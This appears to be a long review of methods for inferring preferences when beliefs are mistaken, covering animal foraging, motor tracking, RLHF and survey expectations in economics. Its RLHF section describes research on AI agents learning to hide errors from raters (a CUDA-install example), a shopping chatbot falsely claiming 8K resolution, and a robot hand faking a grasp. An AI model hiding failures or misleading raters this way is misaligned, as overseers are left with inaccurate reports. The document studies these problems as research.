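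Such an error could easily go undetected. Imagine two animals that both think food disappears with probability 0.1 per step. The pessimist thinks food appears with probability 0.2 per step, and opens a box once food seems 50 per cent likely. The optimist thinks food appears with probability 0.3, but dislikes pressing the button more, so it waits until food seems 63 per cent likely. Each empties a box, waits, and then sees one colour. After one step, both open the box only if the colour is at least four times as likely with food as without. After four steps, the minimum ratio is 0.97 for the pessimist and 0.91 for the optimist. An observer would need many visits to tell them apart.

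Kwon and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement with a task called "catching fireflies". A target blinks briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the player has to steer to where it was and stop there. There are no landmarks, so the player must judge the distance travelled from how the ground seems to flow past. The observer knows where the player went but not how fast the player perceived the ground to be moving, so the program samples many possible perceptions and averages over them. They first trained one neural network to play well under any set of beliefs and rewards, so that the program wouldn't have to solve the planning problem again for every guess. The program closely recovered a simulated player's parameters from 500 trials.

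Both tests used simulated agents that fitted the method's assumptions, so they show that the calculation works but not what any real animal believes. Experiments with animals have begun to investigate those beliefs. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye* (2020), Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and co-authors found that the eyes of monkeys and people kept following the firefly's location after the firefly vanished. Gaze is therefore evidence of where a player thinks the target is, separate from the steering that the observer is trying to explain.

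Researchers can also make a player's beliefs matter more without changing the reward. In *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity*, macaques sometimes played with a fiftieth of the usual visual flow, so they had to rely heavily on what they had learned about how the joystick moved them. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, three macaques' foraging depended jointly on the timing of rewards, the reliability of clues and the effort of acting. The researchers varied timing and reliability independently, and an observer needs this kind of variation to separate beliefs about food from a dislike of effort.

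### Poor eyesight or reluctance to move?

People who follow a moving dot with a mouse lag behind it, which may be because they don't see it clearly or because they find quick movements tiring. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, Straub and Rothkopf (2022) tried to separate these causes. Their model, described in *Continuous psychophysics for two-variable experiments; A new “Bayesian participant” approach*, combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the dot's position from noisy sightings, with a controller that weighs tracking errors against effort.

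When a woman follows a dot with her hand, her average lag alone can't show whether she sees poorly or dislikes moving. Suppose the dot jumps 10 centimetres and stops. If she sees perfectly but dislikes moving, she might close half the remaining gap at each step, so that her hand has moved 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 centimetres. If she moves without effort but sees poorly, she might shift her estimate of the dot's position halfway towards each new sighting, and her hand would follow the same path on average.

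If a woman sees the dot poorly, her misjudgments will also make her hand wobble, even when the dot is still, but unsteady muscles can do that too. Changing the dot's contrast is more informative, because a clearer dot should help her but make no difference to a woman who dislikes moving. This test assumes that contrast affects what people see but not how tiring it is to move (an exclusion restriction).

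Straub and Rothkopf estimated people's visual uncertainty from how they tracked a dot, and compared the estimates with results from a standard test in which people choose between two displays. In *Correction* (2024), they report that their program multiplied the standard test's measurements by √2 instead of dividing by it. This made the measurements twice as large as they should have been, so the two methods seemed to agree better than they did. After the correction, one of their models gives an uncertainty from tracking that is on average 2.39 times the standard test's figure at the five higher contrast levels. They say this doesn't qualitatively change their conclusions. Tracking a dot may really be harder than comparing two displays, but the model's estimate may also include something other than visual uncertainty.

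Separating a person's beliefs from their dislike of effort could matter in medicine. *Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, lists how burdensome a person finds movement and their beliefs about how the target moves among the quantities this approach can infer. It notes that physical effort feels more burdensome to people with major depression. A patient who wrongly expects the target to move slowly will give new sightings too little weight and lag behind, and a model that assumes correct beliefs could wrongly attribute this lag to a dislike of effort.

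Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, applied the same approach to a simulated agent that takes a detour. The agent has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side, and it sees its own position less accurately the farther it is from the light. It therefore goes towards the light to find out where it is, then heads for the target. A standard method that left out the agent's beliefs inferred that the agent liked being on the lit side of the room. The paper's method correctly inferred almost no such preference, and its estimate of the agent's visual error was close to the true value.

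An observer could check this by always telling the agent exactly where it is. If it still goes to the light, it must like being there. However, the method represents each belief as a single bell curve, so it would probably fail for someone who thinks her keys are either in the kitchen or in the car.

### Language models and newer methods

In the food-truck model, someone has to list the possible beliefs and desires in advance, which is hard outside a simple scene. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates the possibilities and estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each one. A separate program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

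One of its tasks has a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant, any of which may be closed. An agent leaves the room with the Chinese restaurant, goes through the second room to the third, where it can see whether the Japanese restaurant is open, and then returns to the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the agent probably likes it best and Mexican food least. If it is open, the same path shows no strong preference, because the agent made the trip and then turned the Japanese restaurant down. An observer who assumed that the agent knew from the start that the Japanese restaurant was closed could not explain the trip well.

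The layout of the rooms shows when the agent learns that a restaurant is closed, but not how likely the agent had thought a closure was. As with the student's detour, the inference would still depend partly on a prior, which here comes from the language model's assumptions about what people usually expect.

Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, infer only how an animal makes decisions, directly from its movements and without assuming anything about its environment. Such a description could show that a forager waits longer after seeing a blue box than a red one. But an observer would need to know something about the forager's past experience with the colours to conclude that it thinks a blue box is probably empty, rather than that it dislikes blue.

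## What happens when people rating an AI system misjudge what it did?

Many AI systems learn people's preferences from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two pieces of a system's behaviour and picks the one they think is better. A program infers a reward from many such picks, and developers then train the system to maximise it. Here the rater is the chooser and the program is the observer. The inference requires an assumption about what the rater thought the system had done.

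The total reward over a piece of behaviour τ is its return, *G*(τ). The usual model is softmax choice between two options:

$$\Pr(\tau\text{ over }\tau')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-[G(\tau)-G(\tau')]/\sigma\}}$$

The program puts the returns of what really happened into this formula, so it assumes the rater knows exactly what happened. If she does, enough picks reveal the return of every piece of behaviour up to a constant, which is all the program needs to find the best policy.

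*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which raters misjudged what an AI system did. They watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and the raters approved.

### Judging by the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file, and has to guess what happened. *B*(τ|*o*) is the probability she gives to τ after seeing *o*. These probabilities form a matrix **B**, with a row for each thing she might see and a column for each thing that might have happened. She judges an observation by its expected return,

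$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o)=\sum_\tau B(\tau|o)\,G(\tau)$$

and this replaces *G* in the choice formula.

In the main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log shows only that the driver works, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried and failed to install CUDA and hidden the error. Suppose the rater assigns a 10 per cent probability to a hidden failure.

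| What happened | What the log reports | True return | Return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| The agent stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | 0.4 |
| CUDA failed and the error is visible | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | One success | −5 | 0.4 |

With σ equal to 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 99 per cent of the time, but she would prefer it 27 per cent of the time if she knew what had happened.

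Suppose CUDA installs correctly on half of all attempts. Trying has an average return of 3.5 if the agent shows errors and 3 if it hides them. But the return inferred from the rater's choices is 5.7 for hiding errors, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its failures. The agent would stop hiding them only if the rater assigned a hidden failure a probability above 5/6.

A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90 per cent expects a return of −4.4 when she sees the short log. Trying to install CUDA openly has an average return of −2.5, so the agent learns to try, even though the installation will probably fail, to show her that it isn't hiding a failure.

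Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, raters must overestimate the worse policy more, underestimate it less, or both. They call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The worse policy has a higher expected rating but a lower true return, so its rating minus its return must be larger than the best policy's. The proof assumes that a given course of events always produces the same observation.

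A form of rational expectations would solve the problem. If the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides every failure, a log with one success always means a hidden failure, and a rater who knew this would rate it −5. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knows the agent's policy and the environment, and reasons perfectly, a policy's average rating equals its average true return. They consider these conditions unrealistic. The rater would also have to know how the policy changes throughout training.

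These results come from theory and from simulations in which the rater was a formula, but there is also some evidence from people. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and co-authors in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers and computer programs properly. Those people overrated the models' work.

### If the program knows what the rater believes

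A program given the rater's beliefs could use the correct formula, but that wouldn't always be enough to identify the true returns. In the example, her 0.4 is an average of two returns, weighted 0.9 for stopping early and 0.1 for a hidden failure. The true returns of 1 and −5 fit, but so do 0.4 and 0.4, and no other comparison in the example rules out the second pair. When an installation succeeds, there are no errors to hide, so the rater also can't tell whether the agent was set to hide them. If she thinks both settings are equally likely, her ratings fit a return of 11 for each, but also a return of 1 without hiding and 21 with it. A program that inferred 1 and 21 would train the agent to hide errors, even though it was given the rater's exact beliefs.

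In general, when the rater's beliefs are known, the ratings determine the returns except for a constant and any change that averages to zero under every belief the rater might hold. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. They compared a program that knew the simulated rater's beliefs with the standard one in four settings. The standard program never found the best policy, while the informed one found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings also fitted rewards that would have led to a different policy.

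When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Lang and colleagues prove a limit on these errors that is proportional to the size of the returns. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, in which an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics could reverse the recovered preferences, because the two farmers' harvests were very large and the limit therefore allowed large errors. The farmers' choices also left an ambiguity, since each revealed only the average value of planting.

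### Beliefs about features

People reading a log don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe a rater's belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present. The true return is the sum of each feature's value times its actual strength. Her rating is the same sum, but with the strengths she perceives.

One example concerns code that may contain a security vulnerability. Suppose the rater values working code at 1 and a vulnerability at −5. She misses the vulnerability in a piece of working code, so she rates the code 1. A model of her preferences that assumes she noticed the vulnerability will infer that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities. Even if the model accounts for her mistake, it will infer nothing about vulnerabilities from her rating, so it may still reward them.

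Now she notices a vulnerability in a second working program and rates that program −4. The learning program that is given what she noticed can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her and correct her rating of the first program from 1 to −4. The one built on the assumption that she noticed the vulnerability both times has to fit ratings of 1 and −4 to code with the same features, so its best fit values a vulnerability at −2.5.

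The rater doesn't have to catch every fault. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the returns if the features of everything the system might do are combinations of the features she perceives in the examples. This requires her to notice each kind of fault at least some of the time, and the program to know when she has noticed one.

The second requirement is the difficult one. Lang and Forré show that an approximate description of the rater is enough if it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true description allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest getting one from a large AI model. One copy of the model would read everything the system did, and its internal activity would serve as the list of true features. Another copy would stand in for the rater's understanding. It might be the same model told to think like a typical rater, or an earlier,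 less capable version. The program would use the rater's judgments to fit a reward to the second copy's features, then apply that reward to the first copy's features.

They present this as a preliminary idea and haven't tested it. A model that imitates a person's answers may still internally represent the fault that the person missed, in which case the correction would fail. Their simplest suggestion, which is easier to try, applies when the rater has the expertise but lacks information. The program can fit the reward using only what she saw, such as the log, and use the full record later.

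### Judging unfinished behaviour

A rater who sees everything may still be wrong about what would have happened next. This matters because comparisons usually show short pieces of behaviour, and people may judge them by what they seem likely to lead to. Marklund and Van Roy compare three scores that a rater might give to a path through states *s*₀ to *s*_T.

| Score | Formula | How the rater judges |
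|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t<T} r(s_t,a_t)$ | By the rewards along the path |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t<T}[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)]$ | By how each move compares with the best one available |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t<T} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | By the rewards along the path and what she expects after it ends |

In the treasure example, each move has a reward of −1. One path goes left for one move and the other goes right for two, so their partial returns are −1 and −2. Suppose the rater wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, and expects a further 9 from the left path's last square and 7 from the right path's. Adding these to the partial returns gives bootstrapped returns of 8 and 5, and she picks the left path 95 per cent of the time. A program that models her as judging by partial return has to fit this preference by inferring a reward for going left, whereas one that uses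 the bootstrapped return can attribute it to her expectations.

Comparing paths that end on the same square separates the two explanations, because whatever she expects to happen afterwards is the same for each path and cancels out. If one path reaches the square in one move and another takes three, her choices show how much she minds the two extra moves. The icy shortcut offered no such comparison, because the observer saw only which road the driver chose, not how he would have judged a finished trip.

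The paths' starting points also matter. If both paths in every pair start from the same square, and each move always has the same result, reward shaping doesn't change the rater's picks. The recovered reward would still work on this grid, but it might fail on a different one, as the hiker's did when it snowed.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the bootstrapped model recovers a reward that ranks whole futures as the rater would, even if her expectations are wrong. They assume that some reward describes her preferences, and that she prefers one path to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following the first to the one she imagines following the second. They also assume that, in the futures she imagines, how often each state occurs in the long run does not depend on where the path ends.

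The next table shows whether a program with unlimited comparisons recovers a reward that matches the rater's preferences. The result depends on how she actually judges and how the program assumes she judges.

| How the rater judges | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
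| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model is the safest assumption, but it doesn't protect against false beliefs if the rater judges by cumulative advantage. Such a rater scores each move by where she thinks it leads, even when she can see that it led somewhere else. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return uses the square where the path actually ended, and can be wrong only about what comes after it. We can't learn from the theorem which of these describes people better, because that is a question about psychology.

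The experiment used two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One knew the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. They compared short paths that ended on different squares. The program recovered nearly the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations varied more between squares, and faster when all the paths ended on the same square. The simulated raters judged by bootstrapped return, as the program assumed, so the experiment shows how much data the method needs but doesn't test whether it suits real raters.

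People often value things as steps towards a goal. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, someone cares only about winning at chess, so they prefer positions in which the opponent has lost a queen. A program that ignores the person's expectations could learn to reward capturing queens for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same bootstrapped model of choice.

### When the program's model is wrong

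The program may be mistaken instead of the rater. In Zolnouri and Cayci's analysis, the program estimates hidden states with an imperfect model, while the rater's choices follow the probabilities that the true model of the environment would give.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels, and a delivery is worth 5 if the recipient is at home and nothing otherwise. The evidence gives one recipient a 0.8 chance of being at home and another a 0.2 chance, so the rater values the first delivery at 3 more than the second. If the program's model gives chances of 0.7 and 0.3, the program will divide that 3 by a difference of 0.4 instead of 0.6, and infer that a successful delivery is worth 7.5.

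Zolnouri and Cayci prove a three-part upper bound on the error in the recovered reward. One part comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as the rater makes more. Another comes from a technique that keeps the estimates stable when the comparisons contain little information. The third comes from errors in the program's model of the environment. More comparisons can't remove it, so a developer whose model is poor should collect more records of how the environment behaves before paying for more ratings. The result is theoretical, with tests on synthetic data. It doesn't cover raters with false beliefs, because their choices would break its assumption about how people choose.

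### Rating after the outcome

Developers can also wait to collect ratings until the rater knows the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot which of three products meets it. If shoppers rate the chatbot right after the conversation, it can get better ratings by raising their hopes.

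In the simulations, a larger language model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings. As chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, their ratings rose while the shoppers' real results got worse. One chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. In the alternative method, the larger model also simulated what happened after the purchase, and the shopper rated the conversation only after learning the outcome. With this method, both the ratings and the shoppers' results improved.

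Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even if they are imperfect. What the chatbot says can affect what the shopper buys, but not how well the product works in the simulation, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. However, a simulation that wrongly predicted a product would work well would still train the chatbot to recommend it.

They then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after the conversation, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement. True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest available price.

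| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People first gave nearly the same ratings to a chatbot that helped them and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Among those who used the worse chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. This is direct evidence that people's ratings can reflect false beliefs about what an AI system has done for them. The evidence that later ratings train better chatbots is less direct, because a language model provided the training ratings and people only tested the resulting chatbots.

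Waiting for the outcome corrects only the beliefs that the outcome contradicts. People who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a suitable television would have had no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating.

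## Does asking people for their probabilities remove the bias?

An observer can also ask people what they expected. The proposers in the Dutch ultimatum game and the employees with a choice of health plans answered such questions, and their answers changed what researchers concluded about fairness and risk aversion. A probability that someone states when asked is called an elicited probability. It can replace the imputed probability in a model of choice if people report what they believe.

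### From an answer to a utility

Suppose women who don't want to become pregnant choose between a contraceptive and nothing. Woman *i* says that her chance of becoming pregnant this year is *q*ᵢ₀ without the contraceptive and *q*ᵢ₁ with it. If a pregnancy is as bad as losing *w* units and using the contraceptive costs *c*, using it is better for her by

$$\Delta_i=w\,(q_{i0}-q_{i1})-c$$

With σ equal to 1, softmax choice says that she uses it with probability Λ(Δᵢ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δᵢ)). If *d*ᵢ is 1 for a woman who uses it and 0 for one who doesn't, the log-likelihood is

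$$\log L=\sum_i\left[d_i\log\Lambda(\Delta_i)+(1-d_i)\log\{1-\Lambda(\Delta_i)\}\right]$$

and the observer looks for the *w* and *c* that make it as large as possible.

Suppose half the women think the contraceptive lowers their risk by 70 percentage points and the other half think it lowers it by 20. If *w* is 4 and *c* is 1, 86 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second will use it. The observer can work out both *w* and *c* from these two rates and the women's answers. Another observer assumes that all the women know the true reduction, 75 points, and sees only that 65 per cent of them use the contraceptive. Even if this observer knows *c*, they will estimate *w* at about 2.2, so the women will seem to mind pregnancy about half as much as they do.

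The first observer can use people's answers even if people are wrong about the odds. As Manski points out, the answers only have to describe faithfully what people think, but the observer still has to make untestable assumptions about how preferences vary. Here, the observer had to assume that *w* and *c* were the same in both groups.

The observer also has to ask about every belief that affects the choice. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* models the choice between safe and risky sex using a person's perceived chances of already having HIV, of catching it and of surviving. In that model, someone who is sure she already has HIV loses nothing by taking the risk. An observer who asked only about her chance of catching it would conclude that she doesn't care about her health.

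### Birth control

*Pill, Patch, or Shot?* (Delavande, 2008) estimates a model of birth control choice from interviews with young women in Chicago. The women said how likely they thought they were to become pregnant, catch a sexually transmitted disease or have side effects with each method. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most in their choices.

According to the working paper *Pill, Patch or Shot?* (2005), the women's expectations matched the facts on average but varied a great deal. Delavande also asked what they would pay for a method that never failed. The median answer was very close to the model's estimate of the value of avoiding pregnancy, which is some reassurance that the estimate reflects a real preference.

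Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, report that Delavande's estimates would have been different if she had assumed that every woman had the same, correct expectations. She would then have had to attribute all the differences between women's choices to their tastes, including those that come from different beliefs about the same pill.

Nearly all of Delavande's subjects already used modern contraception. In *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025) studied why many women who don't want a pregnancy use none. They screened 758 women in southern Mozambique and found 651 who were living with a partner, wanted no child for at least two years and met the study's other conditions. The women stated probabilities by placing up to 20 dried beans on a grid. They first practised on questions such as how likely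 they were to go to the market in the next two days or two weeks.

Forty per cent of the women underestimated the risk of pregnancy without contraception. In the estimated model, correcting their beliefs would raise contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points among those women and by 2.7 points overall. Making every method free and always available, with no waiting, would add only 1.1 points. An observer who assumed rational expectations would have predicted no effect from the correction, and would have had to attribute the women's choices to a dislike of contraceptives or a weak wish to avoid pregnancy.

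Miller and colleagues then tested the model by telling the women that 17 in 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Among those who had put their own risk below that figure, the average estimate rose by 23.5 points and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model predicted that a change in beliefs of that size would raise use by 4.8 points. The match is impressive, though the 4.4-point rise is in intended use, not actual use. Women whose estimates had started above 17 in 20 lowered them, but the share who intended to use contraception did not fall.

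The women may just have told the interviewer what she seemed to want to hear. If so, the relation between their stated risks and intentions after the message should differ from the one Miller and colleagues estimated using answers from both before and after it. They found no sign of such a difference among the women who had underestimated their risk.

In *Family Planning, Now and Later*, Bau, Henning and colleagues (2026) study the fear that hormonal contraceptives cause infertility later, a belief that an observer could easily overlook. Among female undergraduates at Zambia's leading university, almost none of whom wanted to be pregnant, only 5 per cent used these methods, according to an earlier version of the paper (Bau, Henning and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who asked only about the risk of pregnancy now would mistake this fear for a dislike of the pill. Miller and colleagues had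 asked women how likely they would be to conceive within a year of stopping each method.

### College majors and occupations

People who like an option may also be optimistic about it. Suppose each extra $10,000 of expected salary adds 0.5 to the value of studying economics instead of history. Half the students enjoy economics more, which adds another 1 to its value, and expect it to pay $20,000 more. The rest enjoy both subjects equally and expect the same pay from each. The log-odds of choosing economics are then 2 in the first group and 0 in the second. An observer who knows the students' stated expectations, but not that their tastes differ, will attribute the whole gap to salary and estimate its effect at 1 per $10,000, twice the true figure.

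Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, a study they published in 2015, dealt with this by changing students' beliefs. They asked undergraduates at New York University what they would expect to earn with each major, how able they thought they were in it, and how likely they were to graduate in it. They then gave the students accurate figures on what graduates earn and asked again. In simplified form, if *P*ₖ and *P*ⱼ are a student's stated chances of choosing two majors, *x* is the difference in expected earnings and γ is the difference in taste,

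$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_j}=\gamma+\alpha x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{change in }\log\frac{P_k}{P_j}=\alpha\times\text{change in }x$$

The taste cancels out as long as the information doesn't change it. In the example, if everyone learns that economics pays $10,000 more, the log-odds fall to 1.5 in the first group and rise to 0.5 in the second. Both changes give the correct effect of 0.5.

For the real students, a 1 per cent rise in a major's expected earnings in one period of working life raised the chance of choosing it by only 0.03 to 0.07 per cent on average. Estimates that used only the first round of answers were much larger. Taste was the main influence on the choice of major, more so for older students than for younger ones.

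The students revised their expectations after seeing published averages, which they would not have done if they had held rational expectations. Wiswall and Zafar value the resulting change in the students' plans at 5.6 to 6.4 per cent of earnings, or at least $3,665 a year. They measured this gain using the students' revised expectations, because nobody yet knew what the students would earn.

Another precaution is to ask people before they choose. In *Ex Ante Returns and Occupational Choice* (Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues, 2014), male undergraduates at Duke University said what they would expect to earn in various occupations, including those they didn't plan to enter, and how likely they were to choose each. The published version (2020) shows that these answers were highly informative about the men's later jobs and earnings. The men tended to choose occupations in which they expected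 to gain most, but factors other than money were also important.

An observer without these answers would have to guess what each man expected to earn in the jobs he turned down, probably from the earnings of the men who took them. Suppose the men who become lawyers expect to earn $120,000 in law, and the others think they would earn $90,000. An observer who assumes everyone expects $120,000 will think the others gave up $30,000 more than they believed they did, and will overstate their dislike of law.

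Koşar and O'Dea describe a study in which the assumption would have reversed a policy recommendation. Adam Kapor and co-authors surveyed families in an American school district where applicants could benefit from applying strategically, and found that many families misjudged their chances of admission. The researchers' model implies that families would be better off under a system that let them simply list the schools in order of preference. A planner who assumed that families knew their chances would have concluded that the change would harm them.

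Beliefs about survival can also be mistaken for preferences. Koşar and O'Dea review work by Rawley Heimer and co-authors in which young people underestimate their chances of living to old age and so save too little, while old people overestimate theirs and spend their savings slowly. An observer who used official life tables would think the young were impatient and the old were keen to leave an inheritance.

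### What can go wrong with the answers

Many people answer 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Some are rounding, but others say "fifty–fifty" because they have no idea. An observer who takes that answer literally is again assuming uniform probabilities. Manski suggests letting people answer with a range, so that someone who still says 50 probably means it.

Other answers are hard to believe. On average, American 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20 per cent, but the historical rate was 0.4 per cent. If an observer used the 20 per cent figure in a choice model, teenagers who took no special care would seem almost indifferent to dying.

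Even careful answers contain error. *Touching beliefs* reports what people said about drawing a ball when the correct chance was 40 per cent. The answers averaged 34.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Random error of this kind makes choices look less responsive to beliefs than they are. In a simple linear model, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w=w\,\frac{\text{variance of beliefs}}{\text{variance of beliefs}+\text{variance of errors}}$$

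If people's real beliefs also have a standard deviation of 17 points, the observer will recover half of *w*. Imputing each person's true probability could work better than using such answers if people's mistakes are unrelated to the truth and the true probabilities vary enough.

Answers that people give to justify a choice have the opposite effect. If women who use no contraception understate their risk to make the choice look sensible, their stated beliefs will match their choices too closely and the estimate of *w* will be too high. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, also considers the possibility that people don't separate their beliefs from their preferences. Asking for probabilities before people choose helps with the first problem but not the second.

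Some people may have no precise probability to report. Suppose a woman says that her risk of pregnancy is between 30 and 70 per cent, and that she would give up at most 10 units to remove it. If she acts on some probability in that range, a pregnancy is as bad for her as losing somewhere between 14 and 33 units. If she acts on 70 per cent because she prefers to be cautious, the observer would also have to estimate her preference for caution.

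Paying people for accuracy does not necessarily solve these problems. A common scheme pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't, where *r* is the stated probability. Someone maximising her average payment should state her true belief. But if her utility is the square root of the payment and she is 90 per cent sure, she does best to say about 83 per cent.

The homeowner by the river, for whom a dollar is worth twice as much in a flood, believes the probability of a flood is 1/3 but would report 1/2, the same wrong number we would infer from her bets. Paying people in chances to win a fixed prize removes the first distortion, because expected utility is then proportional to the chance of winning. It doesn't remove the second, because the prize may still be worth more in a flood.

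Unpaid answers can still be informative. In a survey that Manski describes, working men put their chance of being without health insurance a year later at 15 per cent on average, and 15 per cent of a new sample were without it the next year. They were much less accurate about burglary, expecting 16 per cent when the rate was 5 per cent. *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use* (Kettlewell, 2021) found that 1,528 Australians' answers about their future use of health services closely matched actual patterns of use. The answers also helped predict who bought private insurance, even after allowing for past use.

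### Testing rational expectations with stated beliefs

Economists can also use stated beliefs to test the assumption they replace, that people have rational expectations. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2020) presents a test that works even when one survey records people's expectations and another records outcomes for different people from the same population.

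If someone's expectation ψ is rational, the outcome *Y* equals ψ plus a surprise that averages zero whatever she expected. The surprises spread outcomes out without moving their average, so the distribution of outcomes must be a mean-preserving spread of the distribution of beliefs. In symbols,

$$E[Y]=E[\psi]\quad\text{and}\quad E[\max(0,y-Y)]\ge E[\max(0,y-\psi)]\ \text{ for every } y$$

Under the second condition, outcomes fall short of any amount *y* by at least as much, on average, as beliefs do. Suppose half of all workers expect $40,000 and half expect $60,000, but everyone earns $50,000. The averages agree, but beliefs fall short of $50,000 by an average of $5,000 and outcomes never do. These workers can't all have had rational expectations, because they expected differences in earnings that didn't exist.

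D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, some way of matching beliefs to outcomes makes the expectations rational, but the real match may be different. If half the workers earned $40,000 and half earned $60,000, the data would pass the test even if each worker had expected the other amount. For events that either happen or don't, such as a pregnancy, the test compares only averages, so it couldn't detect the variation in beliefs that Delavande found.

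Random errors in stated beliefs won't make the test wrongly reject rational expectations, as long as those errors are no more spread out than the surprises and the errors in recorded outcomes combined. The more direct test follows the same people and checks whether outcomes average ψ among those who expected ψ. It rejects rational expectations if stated beliefs contain any random error.

D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues applied their test to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked American household heads what they expected their annual earnings to be in four months. The sample had 1,565 expectations and 1,428 later earnings. The researchers first rescaled earnings so that their average matched the average expectation, to allow for an unexpected change in the whole economy. A small p-value in the table means the data would be unlikely if expectations were rational.

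| Group | p-value from comparing averages | p-value from the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.23 | below 0.001 |
| College degree | 0.96 | 0.130 |
| No college degree | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| Six months or less in the job | 0.24 | below 0.001 |
| More than six months in the job | 0.81 | 0.091 |

People expected to earn $50,592 on average and earned $52,354, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full test still rejects rational expectations for the whole group. It doesn't reject them for graduates, but the example of the swapped workers shows that passing the test doesn't prove expectations are rational. The result also depends on reading each answer as an average of the possible outcomes. Koşar and O'Dea note that answers to such questions often have no single counterpart in a model, and someone asked what she "believes" she will earn may give the most likely figure instead.

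Rejecting rational expectations doesn't show how far off a recovered utility would be. Among the 768 people whose later earnings D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues could observe, each extra dollar of expected earnings was associated with about 95 cents more in actual earnings, so these expectations were still quite informative. To find out whether errors of this size matter for conclusions about preferences, economists have to put them into a model of a particular decision, as D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues did for household saving in separate work.

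## When is it reasonable to assume correct beliefs?

Often nobody has asked the choosers what they expected, so the observer has to assume something about their beliefs. Assuming that they knew the true probabilities is convenient, and the economists who introduced rational expectations also had better reasons for doing so.

### The case for rational expectations

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. In the cobweb theorem, a rival account, farmers expect last year's price to continue. Suppose a shortage pushes the price of pigs $10 above normal. Farmers who expect the high price to last will raise more pigs. If supply responds half as strongly to the expected price as demand does to the actual one, next year's price will be $5 below normal.

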